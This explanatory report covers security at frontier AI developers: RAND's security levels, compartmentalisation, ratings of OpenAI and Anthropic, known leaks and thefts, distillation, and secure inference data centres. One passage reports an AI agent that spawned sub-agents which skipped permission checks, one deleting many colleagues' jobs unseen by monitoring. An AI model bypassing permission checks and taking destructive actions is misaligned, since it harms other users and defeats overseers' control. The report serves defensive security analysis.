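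Suppose 1,000 employees know all of a developer's methods, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking what they know. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 63%. If only 50 people know the most valuable method, the chance that it leaks falls to about 5%. Dividing all the methods among 20 groups of 50 leaves the chance of some leak at 63%, but a typical leak then reveals only a twentieth of the secrets. (These numbers are invented, and assume that people leak independently.)

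OpenAI introduced a policy known as "tenting" in 2024. According to Babel's *FT*, staff working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office.

AI agents can undo this work. A coding assistant that can search all the company's code might show an engineer a method from a compartment the engineer isn't allowed to enter. The assistant must therefore be limited to the permissions of the person using it.

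RAND's levels for insights rest on expert judgement. The study drew on 20 specialists, ten at a workshop in May 2025 and ten who responded separately. RAND listed eleven under security engineering, security leadership or hardware security, and only one under AI research. The specialists gave yes-or-no ratings, which RAND combined into five-point scores and used to adjust the levels. With so few people, small differences between scores mean little. The workshop also took place more than a year before state-linked groups began using ARTEX, which lets a small team attempt many more intrusions than RAND's staffing figures suggest.

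A developer can still check its defences against each method on the list. The levels are better read as informed estimates than as guarantees, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the framework a starting point.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (SL-3) on RAND's scale. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

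RAND said the newspaper appeared to be referring to its August research on securing model weights. Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company publishes little about its security to avoid helping attackers. This is a fair objection to the rating's precision, but the true level could be lower as well as higher, since an outsider can miss weaknesses as well as secret protections.

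Anthropic's own account is the best evidence that the rating is about right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers weight security in an appendix. According to rud.is, it says the company's protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer could yet stop such insiders and states. RAND's level 3 includes protection against insiders, so a company that doesn't aim to stop the most capable ones arguably falls just short of that level.

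The appendix lists ten protections for the weights, including a cap on outbound traffic, two-person approval for access to the weights, an allowlist of programs that can run, and hourly login checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the protections work in practice.

An incident in the same report shows why monitoring matters as much as prevention. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. It started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. The company's monitoring recorded none of this, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. If an agent had copied something instead, nothing would have gone missing to alert them. Anthropic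 has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of those machines.

Both companies have been improving their defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, says that the company has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. According to Mathur, Anthropic has since set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. If so, an assessment from August would not have counted them.

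OpenAI has published less detail. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the company said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In 2025, Babel reported that OpenAI kept much of its technology on offline systems, used fingerprint checks for some rooms, and let nothing connect to the internet without specific approval. Those measures would help against a state, but they don't show how well the company handles insiders.

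### Known cases

The public record contains no confirmed theft of a leading American developer's most advanced weights. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US") notes that the Financial Times report offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. The known cases mostly involved information that was easier to copy than weights.

| Case | What got out | Who was responsible | State-linked? |
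|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Thousands of pages about AI chips and the systems that connect them | Linwei Ding, an employee | Yes in purpose, according to a jury, but this doesn't show who directed it |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | An outsider, not publicly named | No, in OpenAI's judgement |
| An American technology company, by April 2025 | Intellectual property from an AI data centre | Not named | Unknown |
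| Anthropic, March 2026 | Source code of Claude Code | Anthropic, by accident | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview, but not its weights | Contractors at data-labelling firms | No government named |
| Anthropic, May to July 2026 | 151 million exchanges with Claude | People Anthropic linked to Alibaba | Anthropic named a company, not a government |

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The few thousand pages Ding took would fit in a few megabytes, so a cap on outbound traffic would have made no practical difference. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government, or knowing that the theft will do so, but the verdict doesn't establish that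 Chinese officials ordered the theft.

**OpenAI.** The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The intruder took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and did not inform the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government. RAND's work on insights covers this kind of leak, which strong protection around the weights does not prevent.

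**The unnamed data centre.** Two consultants at Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, learned of this theft while interviewing officials and data-centre operators, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. The account is second-hand and identifies neither the victim nor the thief, so it is weak evidence of how common such thefts are.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, with a debugging file that let anyone reconstruct about half a million lines of the agent's source code. Anthropic blamed a human error in packaging and said that no customer data or credentials were exposed. The code couldn't run a Claude model by itself, but it showed how Anthropic gives a model tools and instructions for long programming tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such supporting software, known as scaffolding, as an algorithmic insight, so product code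 can sometimes reveal methods too.

In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. The model was reachable for about two weeks, according to rud.is. iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) ("Anthropic accepted chats with bioweapon filters disabled for 11 months") reports that during this time the model ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data. Cancelling the key would not have stopped the contractors from running the model if they had copied its weights.

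A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this on a record scale to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. The alleged 151 million exchanges average about 1.6 million a day. The attribution is from Anthropic itself, which competes with Alibaba.

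Developers can make distillation harder by showing users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. Anthropic found that its summaries clearly reduced what a copied model learned about programming and hacking, though it called the defences "not yet highly robust". According to rud.is, Anthropic also expects that closing off distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive. A developer that makes its models harder to copy through questions should therefore protect its weights better at the same time.

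Some thefts may well remain undiscovered or undisclosed. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion private for more than a year, and in most cases the AI laws described earlier would not require a developer to report the theft of source code.

### How far to go

Stronger protection slows down research. To defend against a state, Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. RAND's levels show how quickly the burden grows:

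| Level for insights | What changes for the staff |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Little beyond normal good practice, such as encrypted laptops and security training |
| 3 | No personal devices for AI research, formal secrecy labels, and software that watches for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Remote work only from approved places, strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report some relationships, and no AI coding assistants that run outside the company |
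| 5 | No remote work on protected methods, government-style vetting, travel restrictions and, for some, living quarters on site |

Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

The ban on outside coding assistants at level 4 would be less of a burden for a company that can run its own. But a researcher who can't discuss work with colleagues in other compartments may miss a useful combination of ideas, and better software can't easily fix that.

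Anthropic's recent efforts give an idea of the staff and time required even below those levels. Earlier in 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the protection of its weights, and began moving more than 100 other employees to safety work, according to Mathur. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

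At RAND's eight-month halving time, a six-week delay gives up progress equivalent to about 13% more computing. One way to judge whether the delay is worthwhile is to compare the time lost with the lead it protects. A six-week delay shortens a developer's lead over a rival by about 1.4 months. If the lead is *L* months and a theft would wipe out all of it, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a theft by more than 1.4/*L*. That threshold is about 12 percentage points for a 12-month lead and about 23 for a six-month lead.

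Those are large reductions, and someone who cares only about the lead could reasonably doubt that six weeks of work would achieve them. The calculation leaves out the harm that criminals or states could do with a stolen model, and including it would strengthen the case for the delay. It also counts the whole delay as time spent on security, although Anthropic was using part of it to make its models behave more reliably.

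Critics of strict secrecy can point out that many methods spread anyway, because researchers change jobs, publish papers and discover the same things independently. Outsiders can sometimes work out a method from how the product behaves. After OpenAI released o1, for instance, competitors knew that a model could improve its answers by reasoning for longer, even if they didn't know how OpenAI had trained it. Protecting a method is worthwhile only until others would have it anyway. Wider sharing can also do good, for example when a method improves medical reasoning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods developers should keep secret.

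A thief without much computing power gains little from using a new way to train large models. Techniques for improving a finished model are more useful to such a thief, because a small team can often apply them with little computing power to a model that anyone can download. A thief who can't use a method can also sell it to someone who can. Computing power is less of a constraint for China, whose leading developers already have large numbers of chips.

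RAND's experts disagreed more about whether strong protection was worth the expense than about the facts. They agreed that it would be expensive, and mostly agreed that it would be needed against a state. Experts from intelligence agencies mostly thought physical measures such as soundproof rooms were essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Each group was presumably judging by the attackers it had dealt with.

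A developer can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Stronger protection for weights makes sense because a thief can use them immediately, and because they can be kept in a few places, where strict rules affect relatively few employees. But level 2 looks too low for a leading developer's methods, because it isn't designed to stop a dishonest employee like the one who stole from Google. A better compromise would be to protect most methods at level 3 and let only much smaller groups see the few that would take rivals longest to discover.

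Companies can't easily do all of this without government help. Intelligence agencies know which techniques other states are using, and they have experience in vetting staff and securing buildings. Rosen wants AI companies to have access to classified threat assessments, and Anthropic also calls for closer cooperation between government and industry. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

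A company that slows down to protect its weights loses ground to competitors that don't, even though a theft from any of them could harm everyone. A requirement would address this problem, but cooperation does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would apply to the whole industry, but opposes a general halt to AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei's company would benefit if its rivals had to take the same precautions, but the argument holds for any developer that takes security seriously.

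### Data centres built to keep states out

Protecting a finished model is easier than protecting the research behind it, because the people who use the model don't need to see its weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes data centres that would only run trained models and protect them at level 5.

The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts. Some of the connections between them are data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. If weights enter through a diode, for example, an intruder cannot send them back out along the same line. Some data still has to leave because users need answers, so the design also sets strict rules for what may pass between the parts. Engineers would prove mathematically that these rules work as specified. Keeping the hardware and software as simple as possible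 makes such proofs more practical and leaves fewer places for flaws.

RAND says developers could build these centres now with proven technology, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and trials. They would be a poor fit for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and updates every few weeks, because the centres' software stays fixed, few people can enter, and connections to the outside are limited.

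Developers would also have to plan such facilities from the start. Edouard Harris, one of the Gladstone AI consultants, told TIME that dozens of the data centres under construction might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security. A developer that built a new, secure centre would still have to protect its weights during training, before they reached the centre. Any copy it kept on ordinary servers for public use would remain as easy to steal as before.
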